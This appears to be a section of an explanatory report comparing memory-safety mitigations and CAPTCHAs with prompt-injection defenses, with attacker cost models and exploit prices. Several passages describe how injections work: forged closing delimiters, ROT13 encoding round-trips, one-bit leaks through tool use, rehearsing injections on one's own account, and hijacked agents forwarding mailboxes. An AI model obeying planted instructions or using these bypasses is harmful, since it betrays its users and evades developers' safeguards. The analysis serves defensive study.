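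Adding random bits works much better. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit computers to have at least 40 bits available for randomization. At their attack's speed of about 150 tries per second, finding a 40-bit secret would take more than a century on average and cause hundreds of billions of crashes, which even an inattentive administrator would notice.

### When a program reveals the secret

Some bugs let an attacker read a program's memory instead of overwriting it, and that memory contains many addresses. If the attacker reads one that points into the library, they can work out where everything else in the library is. The attack then needs only one try, whether the secret had 16 bits or 40. Frequently changing the layout helps more against leaks than against guessing, because a leaked address soon goes out of date.

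Leaks also defeat stack canaries, another mitigation based on a secret. A canary is a random value that the program places between a function's variables and its return address, and checks before the function ends. An overflow that writes through memory to the return address also changes the canary, so the program stops. A 64-bit canary has 56 random bits, and CS 161 calculates that guessing it at 1,000 tries per second would take over two million years on average. An attacker who can read the canary can write the same value back, so the check passes.

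Attackers can sometimes avoid the canary. Some bugs let them write directly to the return address without overwriting the canary. An overflow can also do damage before it reaches the canary, for example by changing a variable that records whether the user has logged in.

These gaps let attackers succeed more often than they would by guessing, but the mitigations are still useful. An attacker facing both ASLR and DEP often needs one bug to read memory and another to overwrite it, and must find both before the developers fix either.

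### Memory tags and silent guesses

Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, published a feature called the Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) in 2019. It uses a much smaller secret than ASLR but checks it far more often. When a program requests memory, the system labels the block with a 4-bit tag and puts the same tag in the pointer, the address the program uses to reach the block. On every access, the processor compares the two tags and raises an error if they differ. This catches programs that overflow into other blocks or use memory after giving it up.

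Four bits allow only 16 tags. If the system assigns them at random, a stray access has a 1 in 16 chance of matching. By the formula above, an attacker who can keep trying has a better than even chance of success after 11 tries. The crash that normally follows each wrong guess protects the user. An attacker would cause 15 crashes on average before the first success, which would make it hard to spy on a phone unnoticed.

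*TikTag* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to guess tags without causing a crash. Processors save time by predicting which instructions come next and running them early, and they discard the results if the prediction was wrong. A tag mismatch in these early instructions does not raise an error, but on Google's Pixel 8 phones it affected which data the processor kept in its cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker could try a tag and tell whether it matched by timing a later memory access. In attacks on Google's Chrome browser and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, this method revealed a tag more than 95 percent of the time in less than four seconds.

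Google's teams reacted differently. Chrome's developers decided not to fix the problem, because they had never intended the affected part of the browser to keep tags secret, and Chrome did not turn on its MTE defense by default. The Android team called it a hardware flaw, decided to address it in Android's MTE defense and paid the researchers a reward.

Apple built its version of tagging around keeping the tags secret. *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, which Apple published in September 2025, describes a system that checks tags continuously on the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. The processor is designed so that tag values cannot influence the work it does early, which closes the route TikTag used. The system also frequently refreshes the random generator that chooses the tags and always gives neighboring blocks different tags, so an overflow into the next block fails every time instead of 15 times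 in 16. Apple's own attack team tried to rebuild earlier real-world attacks to get around the new protection and could not get any of them to work, though Apple concedes that there is "no such thing as perfect security".

Outsiders had more success against this protection. In May 2026 the security firm Calif announced the first public attack on the macOS kernel to work on a Mac that has it. The attack gave an ordinary user complete control of the computer. Calif found the two bugs behind it on April 25 and had a working attack by May 1, with help from Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge* reports that Apple fixed both bugs in macOS 26.6. In October, Calif demonstrated a jailbreak, which removes Apple's software restrictions, on an iPhone 18 Pro. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026) reports that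 an update ten days later fixed most of the flaws involved.

Apple had wanted such attacks to take vastly more work, but a small team needed less than a week. That team was unusually skilled, and the Mac attack required prior access to the computer. Both attacks also depended on bugs that Apple could fix, so Apple could stop them without replacing the mitigation.

### Why a wrong guess matters

Attackers can practice on their own copies of a program for as long as they like and learn everything about an attack except the secret on the victim's computer. That secret is generated independently, so they have to test each guess on the victim's computer, where a wrong guess usually causes a crash. Without these conditions, low odds of guessing correctly offer little protection. The attack on Apache succeeded because the server kept the same layout after every crash, and TikTag succeeded because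 its wrong guesses caused no crashes.

Giving each computer its own secret also prevents one attack from working everywhere. Suppose an attacker makes one attempt against each of a million computers with the same bug. Without randomization, a reliable attack takes over all of them. With 16 random bits, it takes over about 15 and crashes the program on the rest. With 40 bits, it almost certainly takes over none. Randomization therefore moves computers from the insurer's portfolio with correlated losses toward the one with independent losses.

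### Which bypasses Microsoft promises to fix

Under its published criteria, Microsoft intends to release a security update for a Windows flaw if the flaw violates the goal of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Otherwise, Microsoft will normally only consider fixing it in a later version of Windows.

A security boundary separates code and data that have different levels of trust. For example, one program must not tamper with another program's memory without authorization, and a website's code must not escape the browser's sandbox. Microsoft intends to fix any sufficiently serious breach of these boundaries. It also promises security fixes for some features built on them, such as BitLocker disk encryption.

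Microsoft classes ASLR and DEP as defense-in-depth features and does not promise to fix bypasses of them. It reasons that a bypass alone poses no direct risk, because an attacker also needs a flaw that affects a security boundary, or another way in, such as tricking the user. Microsoft still improves these features and pays rewards for bypasses of many of them.

Microsoft also does not count User Account Control, which asks an administrator to approve system-wide changes, as a security boundary in Windows. This is sensible given how readily people approve such requests. An AI company that relies on confirmation prompts to stop a hijacked agent expects more protection from them than Microsoft expects from User Account Control.

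### What Microsoft's comparison covers

Microsoft compares some of its defenses against prompt injection to stack canaries, ASLR, DEP and Control Flow Guard, which restricts where a program can jump. The comparison covers measures that limit the harm after an injection has succeeded: controls on which files an assistant can use, blocks on known ways of leaking data, and user approval. It does not cover Prompt Shields, the classifier that looks for injections, or Spotlighting, which marks outside text for the model. It therefore does not support citing ASLR to defend a classifier that misses attacks.

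The comparison works well for the measures it does cover. An attacker who has hijacked the model still has to get past them, just as one who has found an overflow still has to get past ASLR. Microsoft similarly counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it can affect security, for instance by leaking data, and not if it only changes the model's answer.

File permissions and image blocking resemble DEP more than ASLR, because they enforce a fixed rule and do not depend on a secret. Such rules block only the routes their designers thought of, so attackers look for others. They responded to DEP by jumping to existing code. Microsoft describes another such route for agents with tools. If an attacker can observe whether the agent uses a certain tool, an injection can leak one bit by making the agent use it or not. Twenty bits are enough to encode a six-digit login code.

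The comparison fails for a classifier because the model it protects already has a flaw, mistaking data for instructions, whereas an attacker must first find a rare bug in a program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 5 percent chance of finding a usable bug and a 10 percent chance of getting past the program's mitigations. The chance of doing both is 0.5 percent, and a reliable way around the mitigations raises it only to 5 percent. If a model obeys 50 percent of the injections that reach it, and the classifier misses 10 percent, then 5 percent succeed. A reliable way around the classifier raises that to 50 percent, and no update can simply remove the model's flaw.

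Training can greatly lower the first of those numbers, as the results for Claude Opus 5 show. A classifier in front of a very resistant model comes closer to being a second obstacle. But the two obstacles may not be independent, because a message that looks enough like ordinary work to fool the classifier may fool the model for the same reason.

### Randomness without a secret

Language model output is also random, so the same injection can work in one run and fail in the next. The software usually picks each token at random, favoring those the model gives a higher probability. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones.

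This randomness does not protect users the way ASLR does, because it doesn't hide anything the attacker needs to know. The first guess at a 16-bit secret has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right, however clever the rest of the attack is, but an attacker can raise the chance of fooling a model by writing a better text. OpenAI's restructuring email worked half the time, so if each run is independent, it would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five runs. Raising the temperature is not much of a defense either. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found that temperature had no notable effect on how susceptible OpenAI's models of the time were.

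A vendor normally serves many customers the same model weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model responds, so each customer has no separate secret for the attacker to guess. An attacker can therefore test attacks on their own account before targeting any victim. If the developer has published the weights, the attacker can run these tests on their own computer, where the developer can't see them.

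Such a rehearsal may not predict whether the real attack will work, because the attacker may not know the victim's other emails, the developer's instructions to the model or which tools the agent has. A vendor might also notice an account that tests thousands of injections. But nobody chose the unknown details at random to be hard to guess, and many will be the same for every customer of a product. An attacker may not need to know them exactly, since one template in the Gray Swan competition worked across many scenarios.

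A failed injection also rarely causes anything like a crash. The model ignores the planted text and writes a normal summary, and the attacker can send another version the next day. Some models do mention the planted text. In an example from Hines and colleagues, the summary adds that the email appears to contain instructions to print a certain word. If an application reported every such finding to a security team, failed attempts would be riskier for the attacker. The team would still need to separate real attacks from harmless text that contains instructions, whereas a processor can detect a mismatched tag without interpreting anything.

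### Spotlighting and the random marker

Spotlighting comes closest to ASLR because it can use a secret that changes every time. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft developed it and tested all three versions: delimiting, datamarking (repeating a marker throughout the text, as in "In^this^manner") and encoding (for example in base64, which capable models can read).

Hines and colleagues warned against relying on delimiting, which marks where untrusted text begins and ends. An attacker who learns the marker can put a closing marker in an email, followed by instructions that seem to come from the developer. To prevent this, they suggested choosing a new random marker each time the application calls the model, and Microsoft now randomizes its delimiters. A marker of k characters from a set of N has N^k possible values, so a guess has a 1 in N^k chance of being right. Five characters from a set of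 32 give about 33.6 million possibilities, or 25 bits. A marker that leaks after one call is useless for the next, and an attacker who wrote an email last week couldn't have known the marker that the software chose today.

An attacker who can't forge the marker can still write a message that persuades the model. A wrong address sends the processor to the wrong place, and a wrong tag makes it refuse access. But with Spotlighting, the attacker's words still reach the model, and nothing outside the model enforces the request not to obey them. OpenAI's restructuring email did not need to imitate a marker, because it claimed authorization and described the theft as routine work.

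Hines and colleagues tested the defenses with 1,000 documents that told the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. Without a defense, about half of the attacks succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, when it summarized the documents. Datamarking reduced this to about 3 percent, and encoding reduced it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents, 8 percent succeeded against datamarking and 1.8 percent against encoding. Those are large improvements, but the remaining attacks succeeded without guessing anything. A 3 percent success rate is about a million times higher than the chance of guessing a 25-bit marker, so the odds of guessing a marker are not a good estimate of a current product's security. The exact success rates in these tests aren't either, because the models and attacks are old.

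Secrecy may not even be the main reason Spotlighting works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a test on Google's Gemini in which the software inserted a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. The researchers found that this worked mainly by splitting up the tokens in phrases that would otherwise trigger the attack. If so, a publicly known marker could protect the model almost as well, and an attack that still made sense after the splitting could succeed even if the marker were secret.

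If the software marks only the spaces, an attack written without spaces contains no markers, so Hines and colleagues recommend inserting markers at random places between tokens. They also warn against encoding text with ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. Applying ROT13 twice restores the original, so an attacker can send a command already in ROT13 and the defense will turn it back into plain English. Microsoft's more recent account still gives ROT13 as an example of an encoding.

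A secret checked by software outside the model would be harder to bypass by persuading the model, but a hijacked agent may already hold the secret. Pointer authentication on phones has a similar weakness. The processor uses a secret key to add a code to each stored address. An attacker without the key must either guess the code or find a bug that makes the program produce a valid code for a malicious address. Similarly, an agent logged in to a user's email already has the password or access token it needs. The attacker doesn't have to guess or steal it, because the hijacked agent will use it on the attacker's behalf.

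## CAPTCHAs that remain in use after being broken

Websites put CAPTCHAs in front of sign-up forms, logins and comment boxes to keep out bots, which are programs that pose as human visitors. Unlike address randomization, which hides a number that the attacker has to guess, a CAPTCHA shows the attacker the whole question and relies on programs being unable to answer it. Bots have been able to pass the most common types for years, yet websites still use them.

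### A test built on an unsolved problem

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) defines it as a program that can create and mark tests that most people pass and current programs fail. The paper's examples include a 1999 online poll in which the technology site Slashdot asked readers to name the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. Bots also opened thousands of accounts a minute at free email services, so Yahoo began asking new users to read a distorted word.

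Von Ahn and colleagues, who invented the CAPTCHA, thought of it as a form of cryptography. A text CAPTCHA is secure only as long as nobody writes a program that reads distorted words well, just as some encryption is secure only as long as nobody finds a fast way to factor very large numbers. The designer publishes the method and hides only the random choices used to generate each puzzle. The inventors expected some benefit even from a broken CAPTCHA, because whoever broke it would have solved a useful problem in artificial intelligence. They also acknowledged that many AI researchers expected all such problems to be solved eventually.

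A website can strengthen a weak CAPTCHA by repeating it. Suppose people pass a puzzle 90 percent of the time and the best program passes 10 percent of the time. If the site asks for at least two correct answers out of three, people pass 97.2 percent of the time and the program only 2.8 percent. This works only while people do better than programs.

### One dollar per thousand

Low-paid workers defeated CAPTCHAs commercially before software did. In *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues studied the trade by buying answers from eight solving services and signing up as workers at two. In one example, a program that opens Gmail accounts in bulk sends the image from Google's CAPTCHA to DeCaptcher, a service that charges $2 per 1,000 answers. A partner site shows the image to a worker, who earns $1 per 1,000, and the program enters the worker's answer in the sign-up form.

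The eight services charged $1 to $20 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs. Their median response time was 14 seconds, fast enough for most websites, and at seven of the eight, 86 to 89 percent of answers were correct. One service, Antigate, kept out Western customers with its own CAPTCHA, which asked for the name of Russia's prime minister in Cyrillic.

Workers' pay fell from as much as $10 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs solved in 2007 to as little as 50 cents in 2010, as solving services recruited in poorer countries. Boing Boing's *Virtual sweatshops versus CAPTCHAs* (2012) reports that customers were charged 70 cents to $1 per 1,000. The services were still hiring around 2021, when a researcher at a security company took a job at one and described it in F5's *I Was a Human CAPTCHA Solver*.

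Software competed poorly with these workers because websites could change their puzzles. This reverses the situation with spam, where the attacker keeps rewriting messages and the filter has to adapt. Motoyama and colleagues tested a program that solved 30 percent of one version of reCAPTCHA, now Google's CAPTCHA service, and 18 percent of the next. By then reCAPTCHA was on a third version. They calculated that a solver that cost $10,000 to write and was right 30 percent of the time would need more than 65 million attempts to become cheaper than workers at 50 cents per 1,000 CAPTCHAs. The owner of one solving service told them he had tried software and found it "a big waste of time".

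### Programs that pass more often than people

Better image recognition removed much of that advantage. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the types found on popular websites, then compared the results with other researchers' published results for bots.

| Type of CAPTCHA | People: time | People: correct | Bots: time | Bots: correct |
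|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 seconds | 50–84% | Under 1 second | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3–5 seconds | 71–85% | 1.4 seconds | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 seconds | 81% | 17.5 seconds | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 seconds | 71–81% | 14.9 seconds | 98% |

The comparison is a little unfair to people. The researchers did not know the right answers for distorted text, so they measured how often participants agreed with each other, and they counted answers that differed only in capitalization as disagreements. Ignoring capitalization raises agreement to between 73 and 93 percent, which is still below the bots' scores.

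Repeating the test no longer helps either. At the success rates for reCAPTCHA images, a website that required two correct answers out of three would let through about 91 percent of people and about 94 percent of bots.

*Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) reported a bot that passed every time, although it did not solve every puzzle correctly. reCAPTCHA keeps showing puzzles until it has enough evidence to accept or reject the visitor. The bot needed 2.71 puzzles on average and a human tester needed 3.50, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The bot used an image-recognition model that the researchers had trained on about 14,000 labeled pictures.

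By 2026 an attacker could solve these puzzles without training a model. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) used two free models on an ordinary laptop. One checks whether a picture matches a phrase such as "a photo of a bicycle", and the other finds objects within a photograph. Under strict scoring, the models solved 58 percent of the puzzles with nine separate pictures and 43.5 percent of those that divide one photograph into sixteen squares. But reCAPTCHA accepts some mistakes and offers another puzzle after a failure, so a bot using the models passed 92.6 percent of 500 live sessions. Half of the successful sessions took less than a minute.

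General-purpose agents have a more mixed record. Sivakorn and Gottlieb also gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 instructions in plain English, without writing a solver. It solved 95.5 percent of the nine-picture puzzles, taking 38 seconds on average, and 50.5 percent of the sixteen-square ones, taking 84 seconds. A reCAPTCHA session expires after about two minutes, so the agent often ran out of time on several puzzles in a row. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes a report that a more powerful Claude model, asked to find the odd shape in a set, kept reconsidering its answer until the puzzle expired. *CaptchaMind* (2026) cites a success rate of only about 40 percent for the strongest agents on Open CaptchaWorld, a 2025 benchmark.

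These failures give websites limited protection, because an attacker needs to solve only the type of puzzle that the target website uses and can still hire people to solve the hard ones.

### What a fake account costs

A frontier model is an expensive way to solve a CAPTCHA. Halligan, an earlier agent in the table below, was built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and solved 60.7 percent of puzzles across 26 types, according to Sivakorn and Gottlieb.

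| Method | Cost of 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Cheapest human services, 2010 | $1 |
| Most expensive human service, 2010 | $20 |
| Halligan | $24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, nine pictures | $150 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, sixteen squares | $268 |
| Free models on a laptop, 2026 | Less than one cent of electricity |

Before 2010, a thousand Gmail accounts typically sold for $8 on the underground market. If CAPTCHA answers cost $1 per 1,000 and 87 percent are correct, passing a thousand CAPTCHAs costs $1.15, or about 14 percent of the seller's revenue. If answers cost $20 per 1,000, passing them would cost $23, and the seller would lose money on every account.

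With free models, the electricity for a thousand accounts would cost less than a cent, even counting failed sessions. At the speed that Sivakorn and Gottlieb measured, one laptop running one session at a time would need about 29 hours. Solving the puzzle now costs a well-equipped attacker almost nothing, so most of the cost of a fake account has to come from other checks. Google, for example, had begun asking for a code sent by text message when it saw signs such as several sign-ups from one internet address. Motoyama and colleagues heard that Gmail accounts then became hard to buy at any price.

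### Why websites kept them

Krebs on Security (2010) called CAPTCHAs "little more than a speed bump" for people who create fake accounts in bulk. Motoyama and colleagues largely agreed, but thought CAPTCHAs were still worth having. Kanich and colleagues had estimated that pharmacy spam earned about a thousandth of a cent per message, and at that rate a new account had to send around 100 messages to pay for its CAPTCHA. An email provider could therefore use CAPTCHAs against the smallest abusers and save its more expensive checks for accounts that sent more.

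The inventors of the CAPTCHA explicitly called it a cryptographic protocol. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) instead describes the original premise as economic, a task that is easy for people and expensive to automate. That is a good account of what CAPTCHAs became, because the economic case replaced the cryptographic one once anyone could buy a correct answer for a tenth of a cent.

Websites also learn about their visitors from CAPTCHAs. Many forums blocked an IP address after five to seven wrong answers, and a change in the overall share of correct answers over several days suggested that somebody had released a new solver. Modern services combine many such signals into a risk score. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, these signals greatly affected how many puzzles a bot had to solve before it passed. The bot passed 20 times in a row from one IP address, then got stuck on its 21st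 attempt, and the researchers gave up after about 200 puzzles. When they changed the address for every run, it passed all 100 times but needed an average of 19 puzzles. Moving the mouse pointer along curves, as a person might, reduced the average to about eight, and adding a real user's cookies and browsing history reduced it to fewer than three.

The newest version of reCAPTCHA gives each visitor a score between 0 and 1 instead of showing a puzzle, and the website decides which scores to accept. Websites often send low-scoring visitors to the older image puzzles, and Sivakorn and Gottlieb call this fallback the weakest link. Their bot passed most of the time, even though it used a browser with no history, which should have looked suspicious.

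### Checking the phone instead of the person

In April 2026, Google introduced a check that relies on a visitor's phone rather than on a puzzle that is hard for software. According to CommentCaMarche's *Ces nouveaux CAPTCHA de Google sont conçus pour résister aux IA*, a visitor whose traffic looks suspicious may have to scan a QR code with a phone, which then proves to Google's or Apple's servers that it is a genuine device (a process called attestation). Google says it aims to make automated fraud unprofitable. An attacker could still buy phones or pay phone owners to scan codes, but a phone costs far more than an answer to a puzzle. When Google earlier turned to text-message checks, Motoyama and colleagues predicted that criminals might respond by making money from networks of hijacked phones.

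Other schemes use proof of work, in which the visitor's computer must complete a calculation before it can access the website. An ordinary visitor hardly notices a one-second calculation, but a million sign-ups would take about 12 days of processor time. That is not much for an attacker who can rent servers, or who controls a botnet and pays nothing for its computers.

Google's new system is also meant to tell good agents from bad ones, since people now use agents to shop and fill in forms. According to ITC.ua's *QR-код вместо "Я не робот"*, a website can admit or block an agent based on its identity, its type of automation and its risk score. All three could look normal after a prompt injection, because a hijacked agent in the user's browser keeps the kind of cookies and history that made the bot in Plesner's experiment look much more trustworthy. Asking the user to scan a code would involve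 a person again, but with the same risk of approval fatigue as other confirmations.

### Five and a half hours of clicking

Critics argue that CAPTCHAs mainly burden the people they are supposed to let in. Legitimate visitors spend about five and a half hours solving a thousand image puzzles at 20 seconds each. An attacker could buy a thousand answers for a dollar in 2010 and can now produce them almost for free. Krebs on Security (2012) argued that CAPTCHAs would remain ineffective at preventing automated sign-ups as long as people were willing to solve them for pennies a day.

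CAPTCHAs are also a greater burden on older people. Searles and colleagues found that solving time rose by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old would take about 3.6 seconds longer than a 30-year-old. In a follow-up study, 174 of 574 people who started a paid task with ten CAPTCHAs quit before the end. Participants were more likely to quit when the CAPTCHAs were part of creating accounts, although that version also involved more work. Customers who have to solve only one CAPTCHA to buy something may be more patient, but the business loses a sale whenever one of them leaves.

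Von Ahn and colleagues recognized that a test could exclude people with some disabilities, such as color-blind people if it depended on telling colors apart. Blind people need an audio version of a picture puzzle. Researchers built software that solved up to 71 percent of audio CAPTCHAs, and Plesner and colleagues report that reCAPTCHA therefore limits how many a user can solve. That limit also restricts blind people, who depend on the audio version. Phone attestation excludes some Android users. Punto Informatico's *Google Play Services obbligatorio per il nuovo reCAPTCHA* reports that on Android it requires Google's own software, so it doesn't work on versions without that software, such as GrapheneOS.

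The critics are largely right about the image puzzle. It could make low-value spam unprofitable when each answer cost a tenth of a cent, but free solvers have removed most of that cost. The risk score now provides more of the protection, without requiring anyone to solve a puzzle. A score alone could still lock out someone with a new computer or little browsing history, and the puzzle gives that person another chance to get in.

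### Harm by volume and harm by a single success

Websites can keep using a broken CAPTCHA because one bot that gets through usually does little harm. The 21,000 extra votes in Slashdot's poll made it worthless, but one would hardly have changed the result. A fake email account that sends 50 advertisements is a minor nuisance, and the provider can close it later. The harm grows with the number of successes, so anything that makes each one slower or more expensive reduces the total harm.

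CAPTCHAs can also help when a single success is harmful, if the attacker needs many attempts to get it. Von Ahn and colleagues mention a proposal to use them against programs that try long lists of passwords. One correct guess lets the attacker into the account, but finding it may take thousands of wrong guesses, and the website can require a CAPTCHA for each guess.

| Pattern | Familiar example | Prompt injection |
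|---|---|---|
| Many successes add up to harm | Fake accounts, rigged polls | Hidden text that promotes a product in AI summaries |
| Many attempts lead to one harmful success | Password guessing | Searching for a wording that hijacks a resistant model |
| One attempt can cause the whole loss | Opening a letter bomb | Sending a tested injection to an agent that can leak a mailbox |

Promotional injections fit the CAPTCHA precedent well. Suppose a shop hides text on its website that tells AI assistants to recommend its headphones. A user who follows the advice might buy a slightly worse pair, and could return them. The shop needs thousands of slanted summaries to make the trick worthwhile, so a filter that catches 90 percent of them removes most of the harm and profit. The vendor can also look for products that its assistant suddenly recommends far more often, much as forums watched for unusual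 numbers of correct CAPTCHA answers. The precedent is weaker for hidden text that promotes a medicine or an investment, because one bad recommendation can do serious harm.

An attacker needs only one successful injection to make an agent forward a mailbox. Since attackers can test injections on their own accounts first, the victim may receive only the email that works. A vendor could make this testing harder by limiting suspicious use or charging for it.

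Von Ahn and colleagues also suggested using CAPTCHAs against spam, by accepting an email only if a person had sent it. An assistant could likewise read mail from strangers only after they had solved a puzzle. At $1 per 1,000 answers, sending an injection to a million people would cost about $1,000, which might discourage an attacker who expected to earn very little from each recipient. But an attacker who wanted one executive's mailbox would pay only a tenth of a cent, or could solve the puzzle themselves in 15 seconds.

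## When a higher attack cost is protection enough

Whether a cost such as the price of a CAPTCHA answer deters an attacker depends on how much a successful attack is worth and how often attempts succeed.

### The break-even point

Let c be the cost of one attempt, p the chance that it succeeds, and v the value of a success to the attacker. The attacker earns pv per attempt on average, so attacking is profitable when pv is greater than c. The average cost of a success is c/p.

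Many attacks also have a cost that the attacker pays only once, such as the work of finding a bug or a wording that gets past a filter. If this discovery cost is F and the attacker makes N attempts, the expected profit is

N(pv − c) − F.

Suppose each scam email costs a hundredth of a cent to send, one in 1,000 succeeds, and each success earns the scammer $2. Finding a message that gets past the filters costs $5,000. The second column shows the result if a better filter cuts the success rate to one in 10,000.

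| | 0.1% succeed | 0.01% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a success, before discovery | 10 cents | $1 |
| Expected profit per email | 0.19 cents | 0.01 cents |
| Emails needed to recover $5,000 | 2.6 million | 50 million |

With the better filter, the scammer has to send 19 times as many emails to break even. If the success rate then halved to 0.005 percent, the emails would earn only what they cost to send, and no number of them would recover the $5,000. A filter can therefore make an attack unprofitable even if it lets some of the emails through.

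Suppose an attacker wants merger documents from one executive's mailbox and values them at $1 million. Preparing the attack costs $50,000, sending it costs almost nothing, and the attacker gets only one attempt. If the attack has a 50 percent chance of success, the expected profit is $450,000. At 10 percent it is still $50,000, so a defense has to push the chance below 5 percent to make the attack unprofitable on average. Even then, more preparation could make the attack profitable again. If another $20,000 spent on rehearsals raised the chance from 4 percent to 20 percent, the expected profit would be $130,000.

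### Attacking everyone or choosing a victim

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used this kind of accounting in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016) to explain why most people who neglect security come to no harm. He points out that not everyone online can face an attacker who keeps trying until something works, because even if there were two million attackers, two billion users would outnumber them 1,000 to 1. Security engineers often imagine such an attacker, and so conclude that the user has to block every possible attack. But criminals who want money have to choose their attacks, and their average gain, counting failures, must exceed all their costs.

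Herley divides attacks by how their cost grows with the number of people targeted. In a scalable attack, such as bulk phishing, reaching twice as many people costs only slightly more. In a non-scalable attack, each victim takes extra work, such as researching their job and colleagues. In the example above, $100 pays for a million scam emails and yields about 1,000 successes. At $20 an hour, the same $100 pays for an hour of research on each of five victims. If the researched messages work half the time, the attacker gets two or three successes, and each must be worth about 400 times as much as a bulk-email success to earn the same total.

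Targeted attackers therefore need unusually valuable victims and a way to recognize them, as Herley argued earlier in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. Such victims are hard to recognize when they are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker can tolerate 19 failures for every success. The attacker then needs a visible clue that is about 500 times more common among worthwhile victims than among everyone else. By comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times more common among women with cancer than among women without it, according to figures Herley cites.

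A real weakness may therefore not be worth exploiting. Some people use their dog's name as a password, but *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

Turning access into money is another obstacle. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs a "money mule", someone who receives the money and sends it on irreversibly. Each mule is useful only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce. Herley concludes that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does. He also thinks most email accounts are worth little to criminals.

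Agents could remove some of these obstacles. A hijacked email agent can search the mailbox for contracts or bank details, so the attacker doesn't need to know beforehand who has them. Language models can also do the research and writing that made tailored messages expensive. The attacker would still need a mule or a buyer, and that need probably protects many ordinary mailboxes better than any filter.

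### When added cost deters attackers

A cost that recurs with every attempt deters attackers much more than a discovery cost. If the scammer in the first example had to pay one cent per email, every email would lose money. Raising the discovery cost from $5,000 to $50,000 would only increase the number of emails needed to recover it from 2.6 million to 26 million. Herley credits address randomization with turning scalable attacks into non-scalable ones, because the attacker has to guess again on each computer.

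Raising the attacker's costs also works best when targets have similar, low values. An average cost of $10 per successful attack protects every account if none is worth more than $5. If a few accounts are worth $1 million and the attacker can identify them, the same cost protects only the other accounts.

Some defenses work by making other targets look easier. When a company switches to a more robust model, attackers may move on to its competitors. That is a good reason for the company to switch, but its own figures then overstate how much total harm has fallen.

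The model applies less well to attackers who want something other than money. Herley limits his analysis to financial crime, because somebody who wants a celebrity's password or a company's files succeeds as soon as they get in. A jealous former partner may spend weeks on an attack that would never pay a criminal, and an intelligence agency may be able to afford almost any discovery cost.

An attack that reaches millions of people is also hard to hide. If the scammer sends a million emails a day, the attack has to go unblocked for almost three days to break even at the higher success rate, and for 50 days at the lower one. A filter that reduces the success rate therefore gives the provider more time to notice and block the campaign before it makes a profit.

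### The price of breaking into a phone

The prices that brokers publish for phone exploits provide some evidence that defenses raise attackers' costs. The brokers buy attacks on flaws unknown to the phone's maker, called zero-days, and resell them mostly to governments. The table shows top offers from two brokers, Zerodium and Crowdfense.

| Year | Broker | Attack | Top offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zerodium | Remote jailbreak of iOS 9, the iPhone's software | $500,000, briefly $1 million |
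| 2016 | Zerodium | Remote jailbreak of iOS 10 | $1.5 million |
| 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone attack that needs no click | $2 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | iPhone or Android attack that needs no click | $3 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | iPhone attack | $5–7 million |

The Hacker News reported the early offers, Schneier's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising* the first 2019 offer, and Security Affairs and 9to5Mac Crowdfense's. CXOToday's *Zero-day Exploits Get Costlier* attributes the increase partly to companies making their products harder to hack. But demand also affects prices, and the article Schneier quotes attributes the 2019 increase to both growing demand and greater difficulty.

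Prices have sometimes fallen. Later in 2019, Zerodium cut its offer for a one-click iPhone attack from $1.5 million to $1 million. Its founder told Vice that so many iPhone exploits were for sale that the company had started refusing some. Crowdfense's director agreed that there were more of them, but said not all were good enough for intelligence work.

These are also offers, and a broker can advertise $7 million without ever paying it. Zerodium reportedly did pay the $1 million in 2015. In a better-documented sale, an executive at the American defense contractor L3Harris stole eight exploit components and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. The Hacker News (2026) puts the price at up to $4 million, or at most $500,000 per component on average, but Lawfare reports that he made $1.3 million, or about $160,000 each. A complete attack would probably sell for more, because these were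 only parts of attacks and a thief doesn't have to recover the cost of discovery. In October 2026, hackers earned $560,000 for attacks on Google's Pixel 10 at the Pwn2Own contest (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*).

The offers are probably higher than typical prices, and they don't show how much of the increase came from better defenses. But the payments suggest that a good attack on a modern phone costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which is too much for most criminals.

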